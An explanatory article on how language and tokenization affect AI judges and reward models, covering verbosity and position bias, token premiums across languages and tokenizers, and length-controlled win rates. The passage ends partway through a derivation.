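# How language and tokenization affect AI judges that compare answers across languages

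## What AI judges do, and how text length is counted

An AI judge is an AI model that scores a written answer or picks the better of two. Such judges came into wide use in 2023 because paying people to read and compare answers is slow and expensive. Many judges' scores and choices depend on how long an answer is, apart from what it contains. A text and its translation rarely have the same length, so a judge or scoring rule that is sensitive to length could treat languages unequally. This is hard to test, partly because "length" can mean at least four different things.

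### Forms of judging

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One model answers "Canberra". Another writes a paragraph about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne and names Canberra at the end. In pointwise judging, the judge reads the question with one of these answers and scores it on a fixed scale, perhaps giving the one-word answer 9 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it reads both answers together and returns "A", "B" or a tie. A reward model also reads one answer at a time, but it is trained on preferences to score answers, and it returns a number such as 1.7 that means little until it is compared with another answer's score.

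*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the pointwise and pairwise forms for general-purpose language models, along with a variant in which the judge also receives a reference solution. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift if the judge changes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of its judgments, about as often as people agreed with one another.

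In pairwise judging, the verdict can depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. Researchers therefore often ask twice, once in each order, and count a contradiction as a tie. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that the problem had nearly vanished from the 2026 language models they tested. It still persists in typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text and costs about a thirty-seventh as much.

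Reward models need a closer look, because their training affects what their scores can mean across languages. Developers start from pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the preferred one. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. If a reward model added five points to every answer to every Hindi question, the loss would stay exactly the same, provided both answers in each pair belonged to the same question. Nothing in this objective puts Hindi and English scores on a common level, and that matters as soon as somebody compares them.

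Judges' verdicts have several uses. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval rank chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers. Teams that assemble training data have a judge score the candidates and keep those above a threshold. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one to show. The most consequential use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. A variant replaces the human labels with an AI judge's. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the price of one AI label at about 5 cents, against 75 cents for a human one, but warned that a judge that prefers long answers can train the next model to write them.

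### Words, characters, bytes and tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and a leading space or a capital letter can change how the text is divided. OpenAI's rules of thumb, which it offers only for English, are that a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word.

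The reason is how developers build tokenizers. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent strings become single tokens, while text in a script that was rare in the sample stays in small pieces.

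Computers store text as bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and three for a Chinese character or a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. A text's length in bytes therefore depends partly on its script.

The measures of length can differ widely even for a short greeting. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which introduced the model, gives the same greeting in 20 languages, with the number of tokens under the new tokenizer and the previous one. The English version begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o", says that the speaker is a new type of language model, and ends with a polite phrase. The table lists those token counts alongside word, character and byte counts for five of the versions.

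| Language | Words | Characters | UTF-8 bytes | Tokens (new tokenizer) | Tokens (old tokenizer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 82 | 82 | 24 | 27 |
| Hindi | 17 | 87 | 219 | 31 | 90 |
| Turkish | 13 | 88 | 98 | 30 | 39 |
| Russian | 10 | 76 | 133 | 23 | 39 |
| Chinese | no spaces | 34 | 84 | 24 | 34 |

Which of these sentences is longest depends on the measure and, for tokens, on the tokenizer. English and Hindi tie in words. Turkish is longest in characters by a small margin, and Hindi is longest in bytes and tokens. Russian is shorter than English in words, characters and tokens under the new tokenizer, but it takes 62% more bytes and, under the old tokenizer, 44% more tokens. Chinese has fewer than half as many characters as English but the same number of tokens under the new tokenizer.

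Even the simplest of these counts depends on conventions. Words in the table are strings separated by spaces, excluding the free-standing dash in the Russian sentence. Chinese has no spaces between words, so its word count depends on the software used to divide the text. A Hindi vowel sign counts as a character even though it is attached to a consonant. *The African Language Tax* (2026) sets such conventions in advance and applies the same ones to every language. It uses standard Unicode rules for word boundaries and excludes the special markers at the start and end of a text from token counts.

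Research on tokenizers often uses two ratios that are easily confused. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number the same content needs in a reference language, usually English. The Russian greeting has a fertility of 2.3, against 1.4 for the English, but its token premium is only 0.96 because it uses fewer words.

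A single greeting doesn't reliably show a language's average premium. The new tokenizer has a premium of 1.00 for the Chinese greeting, but *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports a premium of 1.25 for Chinese with the same tokenizer on a large set of translated sentences. The premium also depends on the tokenizer and the script. *M-GATE* (2026) found that the choice of tokenizer can change a language's premium over English by a factor of four to six. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that the same sentences took about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic.

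Studies of judges measure length in different ways. Saito and colleagues counted words. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured excess length in characters so that their results would not depend on a particular tokenizer. Their prompts were in English, where the choice makes little difference because the measures rise and fall together. Across languages, the choice could determine the result. For example, a limit of 82 characters would just fit the English greeting but would fit two copies of the Chinese one.

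### Length bias in English

Length bias is the part of a judge's preference for longer answers that better content does not explain. It is hard to measure because longer answers often contain more information. Researchers have mostly dealt with this in two ways. Some add text that carries no new information, so any gain must come from the padding. Others use human choices as the standard and test whether the judge favours longer answers more than people do.

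Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges on answers padded with repetition. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding anything, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases. GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

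Saito and colleagues studied length bias by comparing AI judges' choices with people's. They first had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer text when the difference in word count was large, but the longer texts may have been better. They therefore turned to a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people often when they had preferred the longer conversation, and much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. The researchers scored this gap at 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where zero would mean that agreement did not depend on length. The people in the dataset also tended to choose longer answers, and Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from similar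 data.

Newer judges no longer all lean the same way on length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports tests from spring 2025 on 50 pairs, each made up of a short answer and a version that a model had expanded with filler, from 64 to 178 words on average. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter. Meta's open model Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter text, at −0.12. Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs, and it rose to +0.14 when a different prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on set criteria. In a control with 25 pairs, each a complete answer and a cut-off version of it, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they can tell missing content from missing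 filler.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the old bias had reversed in later models. All five 2026 language models in their study, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, so the newer models also failed to follow it, but in the opposite direction. An earlier benchmark had padded only the worse of two answers, which made a judge that penalizes padding look accurate. The study revealed the effect by padding the better answer, which led such judges to give wrong verdicts.

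By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no link with length. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human judgments. But the answers came from ordinary models, without controlled padding, and a raw correlation does not control for answer quality. Norman et al. also used a single prompt and English text, and they warn against applying the result to other languages. Padding experiments are better evidence on length bias as defined here, and in them the direction of the bias varies from judge to judge.

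Reward models show the same split. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right ones, then made the right ones wordier, from about 171 to 477 words. An ideal reward model would pick the right answer equally often in both versions. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and overcorrected.

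The researchers then reduced the bias in the finished models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these lists separately for wordy and concise answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represents length. They then subtracted the part of each new answer's list that lay along that direction. On everyday prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five models. Accuracy on a general test fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

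### Three routes from language to verdict

An AI judge may react to how long an answer looks. If the Hindi version of an answer looks longer than the English one, a judge biased towards length will favour it, and a judge that penalises padding may mark it down. Researchers can test for this effect by repeating padding experiments within each language, so that length changes while the language stays the same. They can also compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts in each language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, makes this comparison and finds that GPT-4o-mini favours longer answers by 11.3 points more than people do, while the small open model Qwen2.5-7B favours them by 1.9 points less. It is still unclear what a model registers as length. Because it receives text as tokens, its verdicts may depend more on the token count than on the space the text takes on a screen.

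An explicit rule can also create a difference between languages without any judgment. A rule that subtracts a fixed amount from a reward for every token would do so 31 times for the Hindi greeting and 24 times for the English one. Under the old tokenizer, the counts would have been 90 and 27. Researchers can calculate the size of this effect without a judge, using the rule's formula and token counts for parallel content, meaning the same questions and answers in several languages. The calculation doesn't show how often people apply such a rule to a mix of languages.

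The remaining possibility is that the judge reacts to the language itself, regardless of length. It may make more mistakes in a language with little training text because it understands that language poorly, or it may give consistently higher or lower marks to the same content in that language. Researchers can detect mistakes by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones, or by checking whether it picks the same winner after translation. Neither test detects consistently higher or lower marks if the two answers in each pair share a language, because both marks shift by the same amount. Detecting that shift requires separate scores for translated versions of one answer, or pairs that mix languages. Such experiments still need a statistical adjustment for length, and their results depend on how closely the translations match. For example, OpenAI's greeting introduces a new type of language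 model in English but only "a new language model" in Russian, and a judge that scored the two differently might be responding to that difference.

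## How many tokens the same content takes in each language

Token counts can lead a judge or scoring rule to treat two languages differently only if the same content takes more tokens in one language than in the other. The difference is a few per cent for some languages and tokenizers, and more than tenfold for others. Much of it comes from how developers build tokenizers.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

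Byte-pair encoding starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. Each merge adds one entry, until the vocabulary reaches a set size, which is about 200,000 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Before counting pairs, the program uses a fixed rule to split the sample text into chunks, usually words with their leading spaces, and it merges units only within a chunk. Developers call this splitting step pre-tokenization.

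To process a new text, the tokenizer cuts it by the same rule and repeats the merges in the order it learned them.

The English word "the" has three bytes, so two merges turn it into one token. The Hindi word है ("is") has only two characters, a consonant and a vowel sign, but each takes three bytes, so the word needs five merges. Some of those merges also serve other Hindi words, because Devanagari characters share their opening bytes. But training adds a merge only when its pair is the most frequent in the sample. If nearly all of the sample is English, pairs from a fairly rare English word can be more frequent than pairs from a common Hindi one, and the vocabulary fills up before the Hindi merges are added. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer, which preceded GPT-4o's, averages about one character per token on Devanagari.

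### What the two ratios measure

Write T(L) for the number of tokens a text takes in language L, and W(L) for its number of words. Then

fertility: F(L) = T(L) / W(L)

token premium: P(L) = T(L) / T(English),

where the two texts in the second formula have the same content. A little algebra links them:

P(L) = [F(L) / F(English)] × [W(L) / W(English)].

So a ratio of fertilities equals the token premium only when the translation has as many words as the original. The two differed greatly for OpenAI's Russian greeting, which has few, long words. *The African Language Tax*, however, uses "premium" for the ratio of fertilities.

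Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, doesn't work well for languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer and Burmese, because splitting at spaces counts a whole clause as one word. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, leave fertility undefined for such languages and report tokens per 100 characters instead. Words are a poor unit for comparing languages even when spaces separate them. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, avoid fertility because linguists have no accepted definition of a word and because words carry different amounts of content. They cite a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

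The token premium divides a tokenizer's count for a language by its own English count, so a tokenizer that is inefficient in English looks fairer than it is. Sarvam-1, a tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it uses 17% more tokens on English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does. Arimbur and colleagues show that its Marathi figure rises to 1.25 when measured against GPT-4o's English count.

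A tokenizer can also produce a low token count by losing text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, encodes Chinese five times as efficiently as English. The tokenizer more likely lacks Chinese characters and replaces whole runs of them with one marker for unknown text, though the paper suggests that its vocabulary must contain many of them. Regmi and colleagues check for such losses by turning the tokens back into text and confirming that nothing is missing.

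### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues compared 22 languages in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) and found that speakers of some languages pay more for the same service because companies charge by the token. These speakers also sooner fill a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once.

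Both papers predate the tokenizers that developers use now. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) repeated the measurement on NTREX-128, a set of 1,997 English news sentences with professional translations. Most of the table below comes from that study. Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, so Serval used the company's token-counting service to get Claude's counts, for French and Chinese only.

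The last three rows come from other sources and are less comparable. One Yoruba figure is from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, in which Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) counted tokens in 120 short texts for teaching Python, using machine translation for the Yoruba. The other Yoruba figure and the Swahili one are ratios of fertilities from *The African Language Tax*.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | Gemma 3 | Mistral (Tekken) | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Claude 5 |
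|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.43 | – |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | – |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | – |
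| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | – |
| Yoruba (programming lessons) | 2.37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yoruba (ratio of fertilities) | 1.85 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Swahili (ratio of fertilities) | 1.54 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

For many languages, the choice of tokenizer matters as much as the language. Hindi has a lower premium than French with Gemma 3, but nearly three times the French premium with Qwen3. Chinese takes fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek. The median premium across Serval's 124 translations ranges from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer, so the widely spoken languages at the top of the table are among those with lower premiums.

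For a given tokenizer, the figures vary fairly little between kinds of text. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the figure for Hindi is 1.61 on Serval's news, 1.57 on the general-interest sentences that Arimbur and colleagues used, and 1.72 on the programming lessons.

Premiums don't measure how finely a tokenizer cuts text overall. Claude's tokenizer uses about 84,000 tokens for Serval's English news, while the others use 52,000 to 54,000. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Language Equality has a Price* that Claude Opus 4.8 used roughly 50% more tokens per word than the median of nine models. A 500-token limit would allow much less text with such a tokenizer, whatever the language.

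Regional audits cover languages that general tables leave out. *The African Language Tax* compares 19 African languages under 11 tokenizers, mainly on FLORES-200+, a set of sentences translated into some 200 languages. In all 209 combinations, the ratio of the language's fertility (tokens per word) to that of English is above 1. With the OpenAI tokenizer that GPT-5 uses, the median ratio is 1.88. Hausa has the lowest ratio, 1.35, and Zulu has 2.26. The ratio is 7.36 for Amharic, which has its own script, and 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related West African languages. Zulu and Swahili often express in one word what English expresses in several, so these ratios probably overstate the token premium for those two languages.

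The study also reports a correlation of 0.9998 between its ratios on FLORES and on a second corpus, but the second corpus reuses FLORES sentences, so the correlation is weak evidence that the ratios hold for other text. On news text, which is a better check, the languages kept much the same order, though Yoruba's ratio rose from 1.85 to 2.05.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on parallel text and averaged it over six tokenizers. The average was 1.23 for English, 1.46 for Spanish, 1.76 for German, 2.25 for Polish, 2.99 for Finnish and 3.10 for Maltese. Some of this difference comes from the languages themselves, because the same content can take more words in one language than in another, and Finnish words are long. Ovcharov attributes all of it to the tokenizers because the content is the same in every language.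 Differences within one language are easier to interpret because only the tokenizer changes. Greek takes 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer and 5.73 with Qwen3's.

Arimbur and colleagues measured true token premiums for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The median premium fell from 4.98 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.82 with GPT-4o's, and Hindi's fell from 4.78 to 1.57. But Odia's premium is still 5.01, almost three times that of neighbouring Bengali, and the premium for Santali in its own Ol Chiki script rose from 12.76 to 13.72.

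### Why the counts differ

Serval tested the share of training data directly, by training small tokenizers on the same total amount of parliamentary text and varying only the mix of French and English. The French premium was 1.81 to 1.83 with no French in the sample and 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. A modest share of a language is thus enough for most of the reduction, at least for two languages with the same alphabet and much shared vocabulary.

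The number of tokens a text takes depends less on the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary than on which languages its entries come from. Ovcharov gives the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" as an example. The tokenizers of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have about 128,000 entries, but Llama's splits the word into four tokens and DeepSeek's splits it into eight.

The number of bytes per character is a separate cause of high token counts. A three-byte character needs two merges to become a single unit, so a script like Devanagari uses up vocabulary entries just to form its letters, while English letters are single bytes and need no merges. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same Hindi strings in Devanagari and in Latin letters. The Latin version took 40% as many tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 8% more with GPT-4o's. The comparison can't isolate the effect of bytes, because changing the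 script also changes how well the vocabulary covers the text. A Latin alphabet also doesn't guarantee a low count. Mizo, a language of north-east India written in Latin letters, has a premium of about 1.8 to 2.1 with every tokenizer in the study.

The rule that cuts text into chunks can raise the token count more than either, and it applies before the tokenizer learns any merges. Regmi and colleagues found this when building a tokenizer for Nepali, which shares the Devanagari script with Hindi. They kept adding Nepali text to the training sample, but the token count did not fall. The cause was a rule, which many developers copied from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, that defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a code and a category, classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule cuts a word at each vowel sign. It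 splits the Hindi word है into two chunks, and the fifth merge, which would join them, can never take place.

This puts a floor under the token count that anyone can calculate without training a tokenizer. Merges join units inside a chunk and never across two chunks, so each chunk yields at least one token:

number of tokens ≥ number of chunks.

Under GPT-2's rule, Nepali takes at least 4.67 tokens per word. The minimum falls to 1.14 under a rule that treats marks as part of the word. Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenizers that differed only in this rule, and got 4.78 tokens per word with GPT-2's rule and 1.58 with the other. When they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%, tokens per word changed by only 1.7% under GPT-2's rule, compared with 33.9% under the other. A developer using GPT-2's rule would therefore have gained little by adding Nepali text.

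GPT-4o's tokenizer already uses the better rule, which probably explains part of its improvement on Indian languages. Regmi and colleagues found the old rule in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models they could classify on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A reward model trained from one of these models will normally keep the same tokenizer.

These explanations don't settle whether languages would need the same number of tokens for the same content if developers treated them equally. Arnett and colleagues tested this by training about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, so no other language had to share a vocabulary with English. Within each comparison, they kept the amount of text, the vocabulary size and the method the same. The token counts for parallel text still varied widely between languages.

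The best predictor of the token counts was how closely the training text resembled the test text, which accounted for 24% of the variance. To test whether this resemblance affected the counts, the researchers retrained tokenizers for seven languages with high counts on text parallel to English, so that the subject matter matched. The counts fell by only about 1%. The share of spaces in the text mattered more, although it accounted for less of the variance (16%). Ordinary tokenizers split text at every space, so a language that uses many short words per sentence needs more tokens at minimum.

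### What the remedies achieve

A new vocabulary with more room for neglected scripts can greatly reduce their token counts. Meta enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4 and trained on far more multilingual text. *The African Language Tax* found that the average fertility ratio for the two languages in Ethiopic script fell from 9.26 with Llama 3.1 to 3.24 with Llama 4. But a larger vocabulary doesn't by itself make token counts more equal across languages. In the single-language tokenizers of Arnett and colleagues, larger vocabularies lowered the counts, but the spread between languages was not significantly smaller at the largest size than at the smallest.

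Giving each language its own vocabulary size did narrow the spread in token counts. Arnett and colleagues fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size for every language, read off the size that would reach a common target, and trained new tokenizers at those sizes. The variance between languages fell to about 15% of its level with equal vocabularies. In a tokenizer shared by many languages, this would mean reserving more entries for some languages and leaving fewer for others. Serval's French-oriented tokenizer shows this tradeoff. On texts that played no part in its design, it used 11.5% fewer tokens for French than Mistral's tokenizer of the same size, but on the news corpus it used 30% more for Spanish, 38% more for German and about twice as many for Chinese.

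According to Serval, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes how the program selects merges, so that it favours languages whose text is still split into many pieces.

Another approach lets merges cross spaces, so that a frequent phrase can become one token. When Arnett and colleagues tried this, both the average count and the spread between languages fell at every vocabulary size they tested. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer of this kind with 262,144 entries, which needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on 172 of the 204 languages. Lower counts for most languages don't necessarily make the counts more equal, because the Hindi premium stays the same if the English and Hindi counts fall by the same proportion.

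Models that read bytes instead of tokens from a learned vocabulary still have a disparity between languages, although Ovcharov writes that they eliminate it. The same content takes different numbers of bytes in different languages. For these models, the token premium is the ratio of byte counts, and Arnett and colleagues cite ratios of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, another language of Myanmar. OpenAI's Hindi greeting has 1.29 times as many GPT-4o tokens as the English, but 2.67 times as many bytes.

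One proposed fix is an encoding that gives every character the same number of units. That would remove the penalty for three-byte scripts, but a translation can still have more characters than the original. Serval's French news has 18% more characters than the English, so with one unit per character its premium would be 1.18. Arnett and colleagues likewise found that differences in text length and in bytes per character still predicted token counts after they had adjusted vocabulary sizes and let merges cross spaces.

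None of this helps a model that is already in use, because its internal representations are tied to the tokens it was trained on. Changing the tokenizer means retraining at least part of the model. Serval kept Qwen3's tokenizer and added 24,269 French tokens to it, which lowered the French premium only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### Why fertility predicts errors without explaining them

Models often do worse in languages with high fertility (more tokens per word). In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the fertility of 10 models' tokenizers with the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions in five subjects, translated into 16 African languages. They fitted a separate line for each combination of model and subject. In all 50 fits, accuracy fell as fertility rose, and 12 of the slopes remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those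 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

High fertility and low accuracy would occur together even if the number of pieces a word is split into had no effect on accuracy. A language with little text on the web is likely to be scarce both in the sample that trains the tokenizer and in the much larger body of text that trains the model. The first shortage raises fertility, and the second leaves the model with a poor grasp of the language. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the effect of fertility from the effect of this poor grasp.

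Accuracy is not always lower in languages with a higher ratio of fertilities. In *The African Language Tax*, Wolof has a ratio of only 1.52 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but GPT-4o averages 37.0% on three benchmarks in Wolof. Amharic has a ratio of 7.36 and an average score of 59.3%. Across 15 languages, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was 0.04. The paper presents this as evidence that the two are unrelated, but 15 languages are too few to show that, since a true correlation of 0.5 in either direction would be roughly compatible with the data. The result also contradicts Lundin and colleagues less than it seems to, because it covers only GPT-4o, and none of GPT-4o's five slopes in their study remained significant after the correction.

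Hakimov and colleagues had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages, with rules that let a program score the results. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English, although Maltese takes about 3.0 tokens per word and English about 1.4. The researchers ran each language only once, so small differences mean little, but high fertility (many tokens per word) evidently did not prevent the model from doing well. Among the seven models with downloadable weights, scores rose with the amount of web text in a language. Hakimov and colleagues regard high fertility as a symptom of scarce text.

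To isolate the effect of tokenization, researchers have to change the tokenizer and keep the rest of the training fixed. Regmi and colleagues did this with small models and their two rules for Nepali, measuring how well each model predicted unseen text in bits per byte, where lower is better. With equal numbers of training tokens, the model using the better rule scored 4.4% lower. But that rule produces longer tokens, so its model had also read more text. When the other model read the same text, which took 1.59 times the computation, the gap shrank to 0.65%. They trained each model only once, so a gap that small could be due to chance. They did not test accuracy on tasks.

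In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) varied tokenizers in similar experiments and found that statistical measures of how evenly and predictably a tokenizer uses its vocabulary correlated with how well a model predicted text. Accuracy on tasks correlated instead with details such as how the tokenizer splits numbers and line breaks. Meister also cites earlier work in which replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks. Tokenization can therefore affect what a model gets right, but the number of tokens per word is a poor guide to how much. If an AI judge makes more mistakes in Amharic than in English, tokenization may not be the only cause, since both its tokenizer and its training text are likely to be worse for Amharic.

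## What length corrections and penalties do when languages differ in length

Many evaluation and training systems have explicit rules about length. A leaderboard may adjust its results to remove the advantage of long answers, and a training reward may fall as an answer gets longer. The effects on different languages described below follow from the formulas for these rules. They do not show that any trained system serves speakers of one language worse.

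C is the amount of content in an answer, measured by the length of its English version, and p is the length of the same content in another language divided by its English length. An answer in that language has length pC. If the rule counts tokens, p is the token premium. Some rules count words or characters instead, which can change p a lot. For example, OpenAI's Chinese greeting has p = 1.00 in GPT-4o's tokens but 0.41 in characters. The calculations treat p as constant within a language, although it varies somewhat from text to text.

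### The win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 English instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the model's answer is better than a baseline answer. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and it depends heavily on answer length. GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the baseline answers, scores 50.0% against itself, 64.3% when prompted for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted for concise answers.

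Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh( (length of answer − length of baseline answer) / s ) + instruction term.

Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the function tanh flattens large values, so extra length adds little once an answer is already much longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers delete the length term and average the probabilities that the rest of the formula predicts. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's three scores range only from 41.9% to 51.6%.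 The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction removes only the length effect that the regression estimates. If a judge's verdicts don't depend on length, φ is close to zero and deleting the term changes almost nothing. But a length penalty lowers the score of every long answer, whether or not the judge favoured it.

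If all the answers are in one language, p multiplies both every length difference and s, so it cancels in the ratio inside the tanh. A Hindi edition of AlpacaEval would therefore make the same correction as an English edition with the same verdicts. The unit of length would not matter either, as long as p is constant. Dubois and colleagues do not name the unit in their formula, but it is probably characters, the unit in which *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the lengths of AlpacaEval answers.

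The cancellation fails when one regression covers questions in several languages, even if the two answers to each question share a language. Suppose half the questions are in English and half are in a language with p = 2, and the differences in content between answers vary equally in both. The shared s is then 1.58 times the English standard deviation. A content difference of one English standard deviation enters the formula as 0.56 for an English question and as 0.85 for the same question in the other language. The regression fits a single φ to both languages, so it will tend to misjudge the length effect in each.

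*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues, 2026) used this regression to compare translation models on 200 texts translated into Thai and 200 into English. For one pair of models, the length-controlled win rate was 82.7% into Thai and 80.7% into English, but the combined figure was lower than both, at 78.6%. The combined figure apparently comes from a single regression over both directions, and this pooling could have caused the discrepancy. Noise could also explain it, because 200 texts per direction is a small sample.

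The correction changes meaning when the two answers in a pair are in different languages. Suppose the baseline is in English and the model answers in a language with p = 2. Two answers with identical content then differ in length by C. Setting the difference to zero estimates how the model would do with an answer that is as long as the baseline but has half the content.

### How a language preference can pass for a length effect

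A regression that pools languages can also attribute a judge's preference to the wrong cause. Suppose a judge ignores length but penalizes answers in a certain language. Each pair has one answer in that language and one in English, in random order. Let G be +1 if the first answer is in the penalized language and −1 if the second is, and let the log-odds that the first answer wins be δG, with δ = −0.8.

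The length difference between the two answers is D = e + kG, where k is the extra length due to the language and e is the difference in content, which varies from pair to pair with variance v. To keep the algebra short, take a straight-line regression of the log-odds on D, with no term for language. Its slope is

Cov(D, δG) / Var(D) = δk / (k² + v).

The true slope is zero, since the judge ignores length. Multiplying the estimated slope by k gives the part of the language preference that the regression attributes to length:

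δ · k² / (k² + v).

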